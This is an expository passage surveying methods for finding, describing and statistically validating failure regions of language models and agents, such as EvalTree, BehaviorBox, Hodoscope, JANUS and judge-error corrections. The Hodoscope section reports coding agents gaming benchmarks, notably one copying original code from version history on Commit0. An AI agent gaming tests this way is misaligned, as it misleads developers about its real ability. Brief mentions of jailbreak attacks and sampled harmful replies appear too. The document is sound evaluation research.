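Most methods represent each case as a list of numbers, cluster the cases that lie close together, describe each cluster in words, and compare the error rate inside the described group with the rate outside it. The approach comes from work on image classifiers. *The Spotlight* (2021) presented a way to find related inputs on which a model performs poorly, and *Domino* (2022) used embeddings shared by images and text, which let it describe the groups it found.

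How failures are represented largely determines what the members of a cluster have in common. *ProbeLLM* embeds each question with a description of the error, so that the clusters don't just follow topics. *FLEx* (2026) instead embeds each question and the model's response together, using the model's internal state after it has processed both.

ProbeLLM clusters failures with HDBSCAN, which can leave out one-off failures. *FLEx* uses k-means, which puts even an isolated failure in the nearest cluster, and adds clusters until another one barely reduces the spread within them. To describe each cluster, *FLEx* selects the error closest to its center for someone to explain, with the next four closest as backups in case the first is unclear.

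To measure the error rate, the tester needs a way to decide which other queries fit the description. Keywords work badly for this. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* raised that share to 65% with a longer list of phrases, such as "far from" and "close to", but only after its researchers had read 30% of the location reviews. The paper's tool, SemSlicer, instead has a language model answer a yes-or-no question about every text, such as whether it is related to Muslims.

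SemSlicer's average F1 score over 26 slices with known members was 63.0% with a bare question and 75.9% when a person helped write the instructions and the model also saw labeled examples. Finding one slice among 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators. Even imprecise slices were useful for finding failures. The classifier under test did significantly worse on seven of the 26 slices than elsewhere, and SemSlicer's versions of the slices revealed all seven, with one false alarm.

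Rare slices are harder. The slices in that experiment made up at least 0.5% of their datasets. If a slice makes up only 0.01% of queries, and the labeling model wrongly includes 1% of the others, it will return about a hundred queries from outside the slice for every one that belongs to it. Even if the target model fails on the entire slice, the error rate of the returned set will be only about one percentage point above normal.

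### How EvalTree finds weak skills

A description can also be too broad or too narrow. "Algebra" may cover many questions that the model answers well, while a description that fits only three questions is of little use. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges all of a benchmark's questions, including those the target model got right, in a tree to avoid choosing one level of detail in advance.

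Their tool, EvalTree, builds the tree in four stages:

1. A language model reads each question and its correct solution, and writes a phrase naming the skill required, without mentioning details of the question.
2. An embedding model converts each phrase into a list of numbers.
3. K-means divides the questions into between two and ten clusters, then divides each cluster again, and so on. At each split, the software chooses the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which is high when points are close to their own cluster and far from the others. It stops splitting when no division gives a positive score.
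4. Starting from the individual questions, a language model summarizes the skills below each branching point, or node, so descriptions become broader toward the top.

The software then looks for nodes where the target model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold τ that the user chooses. For a node with n questions, of which the model answered k correctly, it calculates the probability of k or fewer correct answers if the true accuracy were τ:

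P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) τ^i (1 − τ)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to k.

The node passes the test if this probability is below 5%. With τ = 40% and 30 questions, a node with seven correct answers passes (4.4%), but one with eight does not (9.4%).

A node that passes may still be too broad to describe the weakness well. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, "algebra" as a whole might pass. EvalTree therefore reports a node only if all its children with at least 20 questions also pass. Otherwise it continues down the tree, where it can find "abstract algebra".

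The test also limits how small a weakness EvalTree can find. At a threshold of 40%, a node needs at least six questions to pass. Five aren't enough even if the model gets them all wrong, since 0.6^5 is 7.8%. In a benchmark of 4,000 questions, a skill that appears in fewer than six of them (0.15%) can't be reported on its own.

EvalTree also risks false discoveries because it tests many nodes without correcting for their number. If 200 nodes had a true accuracy exactly at the threshold, up to about ten would pass by chance, though the rule about children would remove some of them. Zeng and colleagues leave it to users to account for this when choosing τ. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats slices found from a model's errors as candidates that need separate validation.

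### Does the tree give better descriptions?

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff shows a language model 50 questions that the target model failed and 50 that it answered correctly, asks for 20 possible weaknesses, and keeps those where the target's accuracy is lowest. QualEval makes a flat list of 20 skills and assigns each question to two of them.

Nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses, so the researchers invented a model and planted ten weaknesses in it, all mathematical skills. In one version, the model had a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, and each weakness that a question involved multiplied this by 0.2, so a question involving one weakness had a 14% chance of a correct answer. In the table, precision is roughly the share of questions under the reported weaknesses that belonged to a planted one, and recall is the share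 of planted-weakness questions that the reports covered.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 48% | 95% | 64% |
| QualEval | 35% | almost 100% | 52% |
| EvalTree | 71% | 81% | 75% |

The other methods had high recall because their descriptions were broad. One planted weakness was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. EvalTree named these formulas, while the others reported only broader topics, such as polynomials and their roots. TextDiff was also imprecise on real results. It listed matrices and determinants among ten weaknesses of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but the model answered 60% of new questions on this topic correctly, compared with 48.7% overall.

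The planted weaknesses suited EvalTree, however, because they were the kind of skills it uses to sort questions. The experiment doesn't show whether EvalTree would detect other kinds of weakness, such as a tendency to overlook the last sentence of a long question.

A second experiment tested whether the descriptions help developers fix a model. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 training examples aimed at the weaknesses that EvalTree had found. After training on these, Llama's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, 2.5 times the gain from examples aimed at mathematics in general. A small coding model's accuracy on Python data-science problems rose from 29.2% to 36.9%. With a different clustering algorithm, the mathematics result was about the same but coding accuracy reached only 33.4%, so the exact shape of the tree sometimes matters.

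EvalTree also revealed a problem with using human votes to identify failures. In Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. At a node about ethical communication in sensitive contexts, small models such as Alpaca 13B ranked far above GPT-4. About 20% of the requests at this node were toxic, compared with 5% overall. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters preferred it 87% of the time. GPT-4 often lost votes by refusing, which its developer would not count as a failure.

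### Asking about the most informative cases

A developer can also define a slice by training a small classifier to recognize its members, but someone has to label the training examples. Zhang and colleagues studied how few labels are enough. In *active slice discovery*, the software starts with some cases that a person has marked as inside or outside the slice. It trains a classifier on them, uses the classifier to choose the next case for a person to label, and retrains with the new label. This is also adaptive search, but it chooses cases for a person to label rather than queries to send to the target model.

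The experiment used online comments labeled for toxicity. Some slices contained comments that mentioned a group, such as women or Christians, and others contained comments with a certain reaction, such as "disagree" or "sad". The experiment represented each comment with numbers taken from inside Llama 3.1 8B, either the raw list from a late layer or the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that re-expresses such a list using a few active features out of many. These features are often easier to interpret.

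Zhang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next comment. Three were based on uncertainty: lowest confidence, highest entropy, and smallest gap between the two most likely answers. For a yes-or-no question, these three rules are equivalent, because each picks the comment whose estimated probability of belonging to the slice is closest to 50%. Three other rules favored a varied set of comments, and the last chose at random. The uncertainty rules needed the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy.

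On several slices, 2% to 10% of the available labels were enough for competitive accuracy. On the "disagree" slice, a small neural network using the raw numbers recognized members with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, or 2% of the 12,504 available. With the sparse features, it reached only 82.2% after 1,460 labels. A simpler linear classifier did better with the sparse features, reaching 83.0% after 1,000 labels, or about 8% of those available, compared with 81.0% after 3,500 labels with the raw numbers. Slices about women and Christians needed only a few hundred labels, probably because their members share obvious words. In contrast, the linear classifier improved little on "disagree" and "sad" before 1,000 labels.

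These figures are less impressive than they look. The 85.8% accuracy is hard to interpret without the size of the slice, because if a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. The researchers also report the best test-set accuracy reached at any point, which favors lucky results. More importantly, they chose slices already labeled in the dataset, whether or not a model failed on them especially often. The experiment shows that a person can teach software to recognize a known group with little effort, but finding a new group of failures requires noticing its first few members.

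### Comparing two models word by word

The methods so far start from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Comparing models can reveal differences without such marks. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. They analyze single words in context, such as "were" in "if you were".

For each word, their tool BehaviorBox combines 768 numbers that represent the word in context with the probabilities that the two models assigned to it. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on these lists of 770 numbers. The encoder turns a list x into 3,000 features, of which about 50 are active for an average word, and the decoder tries to reconstruct x from them:

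features = keep the largest of ReLU(W₁x + b₁), reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make the reconstruction as close to x as possible. Only two of the 770 numbers are probabilities, so they could have little effect on training. BehaviorBox therefore scales them up to make up 70% of the list's total size.

A word can have several features, whereas it can belong to only one cluster. For each feature, BehaviorBox collects up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. It keeps the feature if the median difference between the two models' probabilities for those words is more than 0.1, or if one model typically assigns at least e (about 2.7) times the probability that the other does. A language model then describes what the words have in common and checks its description. The researchers corrected or discarded descriptions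 that didn't fit.

Tjuatja and Neubig used this method to compare models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families on about 80 million words. The two 7-billion-parameter models had almost the same perplexity, 9.86 for Llama and 9.80 for OLMo, which means they predicted text about equally well on average. Yet comparisons between the families produced more distinct features than any others. For example, Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo was better at predicting some commas and semicolons.

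The researchers generated 500 texts with each of the two 13-billion-parameter models to see whether the differences also affected what the models write, and counted eight words or symbols. Six differed significantly in the predicted direction, though only three would remain significant after correcting for eight tests. The string "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", didn't appear in those texts, but in a larger set of 5,000 it appeared 20 times for Llama and never for OLMo.

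Many of the features concern formatting, and a poorly predicted comma is not usually a failure. The method also relies on one model doing better than the other, so it misses weaknesses that both share.

### Finding unusual behavior in agents

An agent can misbehave in ways that nobody has thought to look for. Casper and colleagues handled a similar case by having testers read outputs before defining a failure. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) look for actions that are common in one group of agent runs but not in others. The groups may be runs of different models on the same benchmark, or of the same model on different tasks.

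Hodoscope first has a language model summarize each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out names of files and libraries, because otherwise the actions would cluster by software project. The tool then embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map. For each group g, it estimates how densely the group's actions cover each point p, which gives f_g(p), and calculates

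Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − the average density of the other groups at p.

A high Δ marks behavior that is unusually common in group g. To choose which actions to suggest for reading, the tool scores each one by multiplying a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. This favors actions that are distinctive of the group and unlike earlier ones. A person then decides whether the suggested actions are harmful.

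On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from software projects, the map showed a cluster of actions that was unusually large for the model MiniMax-M2.5. The agent was copying the original code from each project's version history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the old history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and it took nearly four times as long. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. The scores are consistent with a test of 16 tasks, in which case MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the other models lost about two each. Those smaller drops could partly be chance.

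Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a person would have to read before finding the first confirmed case of cheating. Besides Commit0, they used ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench. An agent can pass ImpossibleBench's coding tasks only by cheating, and in SWE-bench, one model's test setup had also exposed version history. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
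|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density in one group, no comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope was 6 to 23 times as fast as random reading, but comparing groups mattered only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, choosing actions from dense parts of the target group's own map worked about as well. Choosing actions only for their distance from one another was slower than random reading.

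Unlike a model acting as judge, this method doesn't need anyone to describe the misbehavior first. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the version history on SWE-bench, it classified this as routine, and flagged it as a problem only after being given a report about it. Describing a newly found behavior to a judge can help, but not always. Adding six examples of cheating from Hodoscope to the judge's instructions raised the share of cheating runs that GPT-4.1 caught from 36% to 44%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. For GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, the share fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because it focused too much on the examples.

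If misbehavior is equally common in every group, comparing the groups reveals little, and behavior that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

### When failures share a cause but not a topic

Grouping failures by topic or skill can hide which ones a developer could fix together. Suppose a model ignores the last part of 30% of three-part questions, and such questions make up 2% of every topic. The error rate then rises by 0.6 percentage points in chemistry, law and every other topic. No topic stands out, though the developer could probably fix all these failures together.

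EvalTree can have this problem because it derives each skill from the question and the correct solution, without looking at the target model's answer. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) starts from that model's answer instead. A language model compares each wrong answer with correct ones from other models, where available, and names the first major error. It then merges these names into broader categories. This produced 17 categories from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common was faulty logic, followed by leaving out something the question required.

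On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. They included miscalculations, miscounts and incomplete answers. Sorting those failures by the skill each question was meant to test would have pointed developers to the wrong problem. But the error categories still depend on a language model's reading of each answer, and the first visible mistake may not be the underlying cause.

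*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead groups questions mainly by which of 18 models fail them. Of the clusters, 86.7% contained questions from more than one benchmark, compared with 40% when Saban clustered by meaning alone. Some of this mixing may be artificial. Twelve models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled each model's gaps with its average, which makes questions from those three benchmarks look more alike. Also, all the leading models used to select the questions had failed 836 of the 1,253, so those questions may share a failure pattern only because they are hard.

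The problem is clearer in his results on longer conversations. He grouped 363 conversation tests by which of five models failed them, and one cluster contained 162 tests that all five failed. These tests covered ambiguity, writing style and accumulating constraints, among other things, but most came from the longest conversations, so length describes this region more usefully than any of its topics.

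Whatever the representation, clustering can group only cases that the tester has collected. *The Spotlight* acknowledges that its method can show that a systematic error exists but can't prove that a model has none. The methods also need several examples of the same kind. Saban's clusters have at least ten members, and BehaviorBox discards features that fewer than ten words activate. If a region causes one failure in every 20,000 queries, a random sample of 100,000 queries would contain only about five failures from it. That is too few for either method, so the tester would first have to notice one of the five and write more queries like it.

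## How can one tell whether a reported failure region is real?

A search can report a failure region that doesn't exist, because of either selection or judge error. When a tester compares many slices and reports the worst one, that slice's high failure rate is partly due to chance. Judge error can also produce a false region, because a search for replies that the judge marks as failures also finds acceptable replies that it marks wrongly. Testing the region on new queries usually reveals a chance result, but it may not reveal a judge error, since the judge can repeat its mistake on every new query.

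### Picking the worst of many slices

Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong whatever the topic, and a tester compares 40 slices of 25 questions each. A typical slice contains five errors, but there is an 85% chance that at least one slice contains nine or more, which is an error rate of at least 36%. Selecting the worst slice therefore tends to exaggerate its error rate, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that, in randomized experiments, this effect is largest when samples are small and the candidates are nearly equal. A search through many small slices often meets both conditions.

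*Measurement Under Selection* presents JANUS, a procedure for checking error patterns before anyone reports them. Without looking at the errors, the tester first fixes a list of yes/no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long. JANUS then divides the questions into a discovery set for selecting properties and a holdout set for checking them. For each property, it calculates the *lift*, the error rate on questions with the property minus the rate on questions without it.

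To see how large a lift can arise by chance, JANUS takes a property and shuffles its yes/no labels among the discovery questions. The number of "yes" labels and the model's errors stay the same, but any connection between them is broken. The shuffled property is called a *decoy*. Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys, and let R(τ) and D(τ) be the numbers of each whose lift is at least τ in either direction. The estimated false discovery proportion, meaning the share of selected properties that are there by chance, is

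(L / K) × D(τ) / R(τ).

For example, suppose 6 of 10 properties and 4 of 200 decoys reach a lift of 25 percentage points. We would then expect 10 × 4/200 = 0.2 properties to reach it by chance, which is about 3% of the 6 that did. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 10%, and tests every property that reaches the threshold on the holdout set. It confirms a property if its lift there has the same direction and is at least 10 points, with enough questions on both sides.

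### What JANUS confirmed

The main test used 160 questions about documents containing tables of staff, projects and renewal codes, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model. Some questions required a single lookup from a project to its code, while others required three lookups, from the project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary, then to the code. The researchers built in this difference to see whether JANUS would detect it. The model's error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the rest. In several of the errors, it gave the vendor's or subsidiary's key instead of the renewal code.

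JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties. Five of the six involved long chains, alone or combined with something else, so they probably reflect a single weakness. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables. For long chains, the lift was 67 points in the discovery set and 48 in the holdout set, so even a real pattern can look larger in the data used to find it.

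The researchers then tried JANUS on two public benchmarks where nobody knew the true failure patterns. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model got 66 of 150 questions wrong. On the shorter documents in LongBench v2, it got 59 of 115 wrong. JANUS tested 7 properties on the first and 41 on the second, and none passed the discovery stage.

SliceLine, a 2021 method that searches combinations of properties for groups with high error rates, returned groups for both benchmarks. On MuSiQue, the groups' error rates were 55% to 57%, compared with 44% overall. On LongBench v2, they were 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. The group with 93% combined three properties: a relatively short document, a question that shared many words with it, and few names. Such a group is hard to interpret because so many are possible. With 40 yes/no properties, there are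 79,040 ways to choose three and specify a value for each.

A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows that such patterns can weaken under further testing. Of 34 properties, 20 had a lift of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one had a larger lift than 95% of the decoys, and its lift shrank from −36 points to −5 in the holdout set. These results don't prove that SliceLine's groups are false, however, because JANUS didn't test the same combinations and misses many real differences.

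### How often JANUS is wrong

*Measurement Under Selection* also compares JANUS with Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard method from 1995. It computes a p-value for each property, which is the probability of a lift at least as large as the one observed if the property had nothing to do with the errors. It then finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most q × r / L, where L is the number of properties and q is the tolerated share of false discoveries, and selects the r properties with the smallest p-values. The one LongBench property that beat the decoys had a p-value of 0.008, which would look convincing if no other properties had been tested. But with 34 properties and q = 10%, a property that qualifies alone needs a p-value below 0.003.

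With q = 10% and the same holdout check, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties as JANUS in the main test and none on the benchmarks. To compare false reports, the researchers shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so any pattern JANUS confirmed had to be false. They also simulated data with one real pattern to see how often JANUS confirmed it.

| Setup | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | False report, JANUS | JANUS confirms a true 10-point difference | Difference JANUS confirms 80% of the time |
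|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 46–47 points |

JANUS made more false reports in every setup. In the LongBench setup, it was more likely to report something when there was nothing to find than to confirm one particular true difference of 10 points, though the false reports could come from any of 41 properties. These false reports were partly due to using only 100 decoys. With so few, none may reach a high threshold even though chance could produce a lift that large, and the estimated false discovery proportion is then zero. In a repeat of the simulation, using 1,000 decoys reduced false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%. For a fixed list of yes/no properties, a tester may as well use Benjamini–Hochberg.

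The low detection rates are mostly due to the small samples, which would limit any method. A planning formula in the paper shows how much worse this gets for rare slices. Let a be the error rate inside the slice, b the rate outside it, and π the slice's share of the questions. For an 80% chance of seeing a difference of at least 10 points in the holdout set, the tester needs about

0.71 × [a(1 − a)/π + b(1 − b)/(1 − π)] / (a − b − 0.1)²

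holdout questions. Suppose the model fails on 30% of questions in the slice and 10% elsewhere. If the slice contains half of all questions, 43 are enough. If it contains 1%, the tester needs about 1,500, and if it contains 0.01%, about 149,000. In both of the last two cases, only about 15 of the questions belong to the slice, and nearly all the rest add no useful information. The formula is rough for such small groups, and it doesn't include the questions needed for discovery.

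### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a target model fails on 0.1% of queries, and a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of good replies. In 100,000 replies, the judge flags all 100 failures and also 999 of the 99,900 good replies. Only 9% of the flagged replies are real failures. In general, if r is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

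r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f).

In a region where the target model fails on 40% of queries, 98.5% of the same judge's flags would be correct. This makes a region easier to verify than a scattered set of failures, if the judge is as accurate inside the region as elsewhere.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in real traffic at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. In 2.5 million automatic evaluations over six months, the company's judges flagged 140,000 failures, but a second judge disagreed with 94% of them. When a vendor updated one of the judge models, the share of replies that passed a factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a single day, though the replies had not become worse.

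The team chose the best judge model for each type of failure and rewrote the instructions to reserve a "fail" for clear cases. For many types, it also ran the judge up to five times and counted a failure only if every run returned a "fail". On a set of difficult test cases, the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 49% (43 of 88). The new judges still flagged all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a check. But those failures were deliberately unambiguous, so the check doesn't show how many subtle ones the stricter rules miss.

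An adaptive search amplifies judge error because it moves toward whatever the judge flags. Even random errors can produce a false failure. If a query never causes a real failure but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the replies, a tester who samples 100 replies has a 63% chance of seeing at least one flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in attacks on four open models. One attack, which tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, ranked strongest in one comparison but weakest after the researchers corrected for the share of flags that human labelers had confirmed.

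In the same study, four safety judges did only slightly better than guessing on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. They would do better on ordinary replies, because people had labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged. But a tester who uses a judge to guide the search will end up with a similar set. Using more judges did not reliably help, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label.

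Separate test data doesn't correct for a biased judge. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that, in decisions based on predictive models, bias in the evaluation model remains even when selection and evaluation use different samples. A tester therefore needs people to label some of the replies from the region, including some that the judge passed.

These labels also make it possible to correct the measured failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that medical statisticians have used since 1978. In terms of failures, it is

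true failure rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the judge flags 40% of replies in a region and, according to human labels, catches 90% of real failures there and wrongly flags 20% of good replies. The corrected failure rate is (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 29%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust the threshold of a test. With this judge, a region with a true failure rate of 10% would have a flagged rate of 27%, so to show that the true rate is above 10%, a tester has to show that the flagged rate is above 27%.

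The correction also accounts for failures that the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that developers should account for these when they report the quality of agents that handle transactions. The correction works only if s and f are the same in the labeled sample as in the replies being measured. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labeled replies are enough for a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useful for a region with a high failure rate, but not for an overall rate of 0.1%. If the judge wrongly flags about 1% of good replies, a tester would need roughly 38,000 labeled good replies to estimate that percentage to within 0.1 points. Even then, an error of 0.1 points could double the estimated failure rate or reduce it to zero.

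### Do people describe the region correctly?

Even when a group of failures is real, the person looking at it may describe it wrongly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with an image model that detects objects such as trains and giraffes. They took 20 slices from each of two slice discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and used 20 random samples of images that the model had got wrong as a baseline. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these image sets, with up to 20 images in each, and described a group on which they thought the model did badly.

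The researchers then looked for new images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The descriptions they checked were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random samples. Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant.

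Descriptions that fitted a slice well were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out the failures within a group and leave out similar images that the model handles well, which would mislead people as in the earlier negation example. People also disagreed about what they saw. Only a quarter of the slices received equivalent descriptions from all three people who looked at them.

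These tools and the model are now old, and people may find text easier or harder to describe than images. The closest later study on language models, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), tested whether automatic methods could recover known weaknesses, rather than repeating the experiment. These weaknesses included particular school mathematics skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. A judge scored how closely the methods' descriptions matched these weaknesses, from 1 to 5. Showing GPT-4o all the failures and asking what they had in common scored between 2.2 and 4.5, depending on the model, the subject and whether GPT-4o also saw the model's reasoning. A clustering method never scored above 3.3. The researchers found that descriptions with a score of 3 often left out something important.

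Stringham and colleagues also taught 20 people a list of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. Afterwards, 18 of them were better at predicting which questions the model would get wrong, though they saw the same questions both times and there was no control group. But on questions about moral scenarios, the participants' accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. The researchers found that people had applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't clearly fit, so a description can mislead the people who use it even when it is true of the failures it was based on.

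### Testing the description on new queries

A tester who has a description of the region can avoid the sample-size problem for rare slices by writing new queries. After settling on the description, the tester writes perhaps 100 queries that fit it and 100 similar ones that don't, then compares the failure rates. If 30 of the first 100 fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on such queries is about 21% to 40%. Gao and colleagues made this kind of check when they retrieved new pictures for the topics that people had found with AdaVision.

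Many reported patterns fail when tested on new queries. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, had language models search for patterns in other models' behavior, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They tested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. On the text tasks, an estimated 27% of the patterns reported by an adaptive investigator agent were false, compared with 93% when the researchers asked the target model about its own behavior. On the image tasks, the figures for the five methods ranged from 51% to 67%. Some of the patterns that failed may have been real but too weak for 100 queries to confirm.

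One remedy is to spend half the queries on the search and the other half on testing what it found. Madras and colleagues then choose which patterns to report using *e-values*. An e-value measures the evidence for a pattern and averages at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. If there are K candidates and the tolerated share of false discoveries is α, the tester can report k of them if each has an e-value of at least K / (k × α). With 20 candidates and α = 10%, reporting one pattern requires an e-value of at least 200, while reporting five requires at least 40 for each. This reduced the share of false discoveries to about 2% for the investigator agent on text tasks, but across all methods and tasks it reduced the number of true patterns reported by 36% on average.

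Their own method, DISCO, recovers this loss by combining the search and the tests. It tests a pattern in batches, multiplies the e-values from each batch, and drops patterns that look unpromising. For the strictest statistical guarantee, one version hides the target model's replies from the model that chooses the next pattern. That model receives only the earlier patterns, how often DISCO has tested them, and a rough level of evidence for each. Most adaptive methods rely on the details that this version withholds. Averaged over both versions, DISCO found 7.1 true patterns per run on the text tasks, compared with 4.0 for the investigator agent without any filter, and about 1% or fewer of DISCO's reports were false.

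New queries are weaker evidence when the same tester model also wrote the original ones. Suppose a tester model tends to write long, formal questions, and the target model fails on those that contain a negation. The failure region is reported as questions with negations. The tester model then writes 100 new questions with negations, all of them long and formal, and the target fails on many of them. The weakness is real, but the description is too broad because it omits length and formality, and users who write short questions may never encounter the problem. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns they found may hold only for one way of generating prompts.

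Asking the tester model for variety may not produce varied tests. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues had three models write texts for a translation test and told them to vary the topic, length and style. Each model's texts were more similar to its own texts on other topics than to the other models' texts. The texts were in Bemba and Aymara, which the models handle poorly, and Xu and colleagues expect the effect to be minimal in widely used languages. The models also ranked their own translations too highly, and this bias grew when the same model both wrote the test and judged the results. *Silencer* (2025) reports a similar bias in tests of mathematics and language understanding.

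A tester can make the check more independent by giving the description, without any of the failures, to a different model or a person and asking for new queries. Real user messages that fit the description are even better, if any exist. If the target fails on 40% of the first tester model's queries but 3% of the second's, the description probably leaves out something that the first model's queries have in common. Comparing the two sets should help the tester find it.

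## Can failures at deployment scale be forecast from a small test?

The checks in the last section start from failures a tester has already found. A developer may instead have a thousand queries that all passed and want to know whether any of the next billion will fail. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed measuring how close each passing query came to failing and extrapolating from the queries that came closest.

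Close calls exist because models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. A single refusal therefore doesn't show whether a query's elicitation probability is zero or one in a thousand.

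### Three measures of risk

The elicitation probability of query i, written pᵢ, is the chance that one sampled reply to it is a failure. Jones and colleagues define three risks for n queries.

The *worst-query risk* is the largest of the n elicitation probabilities. If the queries are jailbreak attempts, it measures how well the best one works. The *behavior frequency* is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, so it counts only queries that fail routinely. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

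1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A model's worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. Suppose a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The worst-query risk is one in a million, and no query comes near a threshold of 0.5. But the chance that every reply passes is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the aggregate risk is about 63%. The aggregate risk would be the same if one query failed 63% of the time and the rest never failed. A developer could fix that second model by dealing with one query, but the first model has no single query to fix.

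All three risks depend heavily on the highest elicitation probabilities, which a small test probably won't include. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but a developer expecting 100,000 queries needs Q(100,000).

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

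ψ = −log(−log p).

All logarithms here are natural. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a straight line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard forms. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value of at most x is exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. The survival function S(x), the probability of a value above x, is therefore

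S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), with ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β).

When x is large, ε is small and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε. Taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β,

which is a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues assume that the individual scores have the same kind of tail, so that log S(ψ) = aψ + b for high scores, with a negative slope a. They estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

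The forecast follows from the definition of the one-in-n level. Write q(n) for the score that one query in n exceeds, so S(q(n)) = 1/n. Then

−log n = a q(n) + b, and so q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

The paper prints log n − b instead of log n + b, apparently by mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign. Reversing the first step turns the score back into a probability: Q(n) = exp(−exp(−q(n))).

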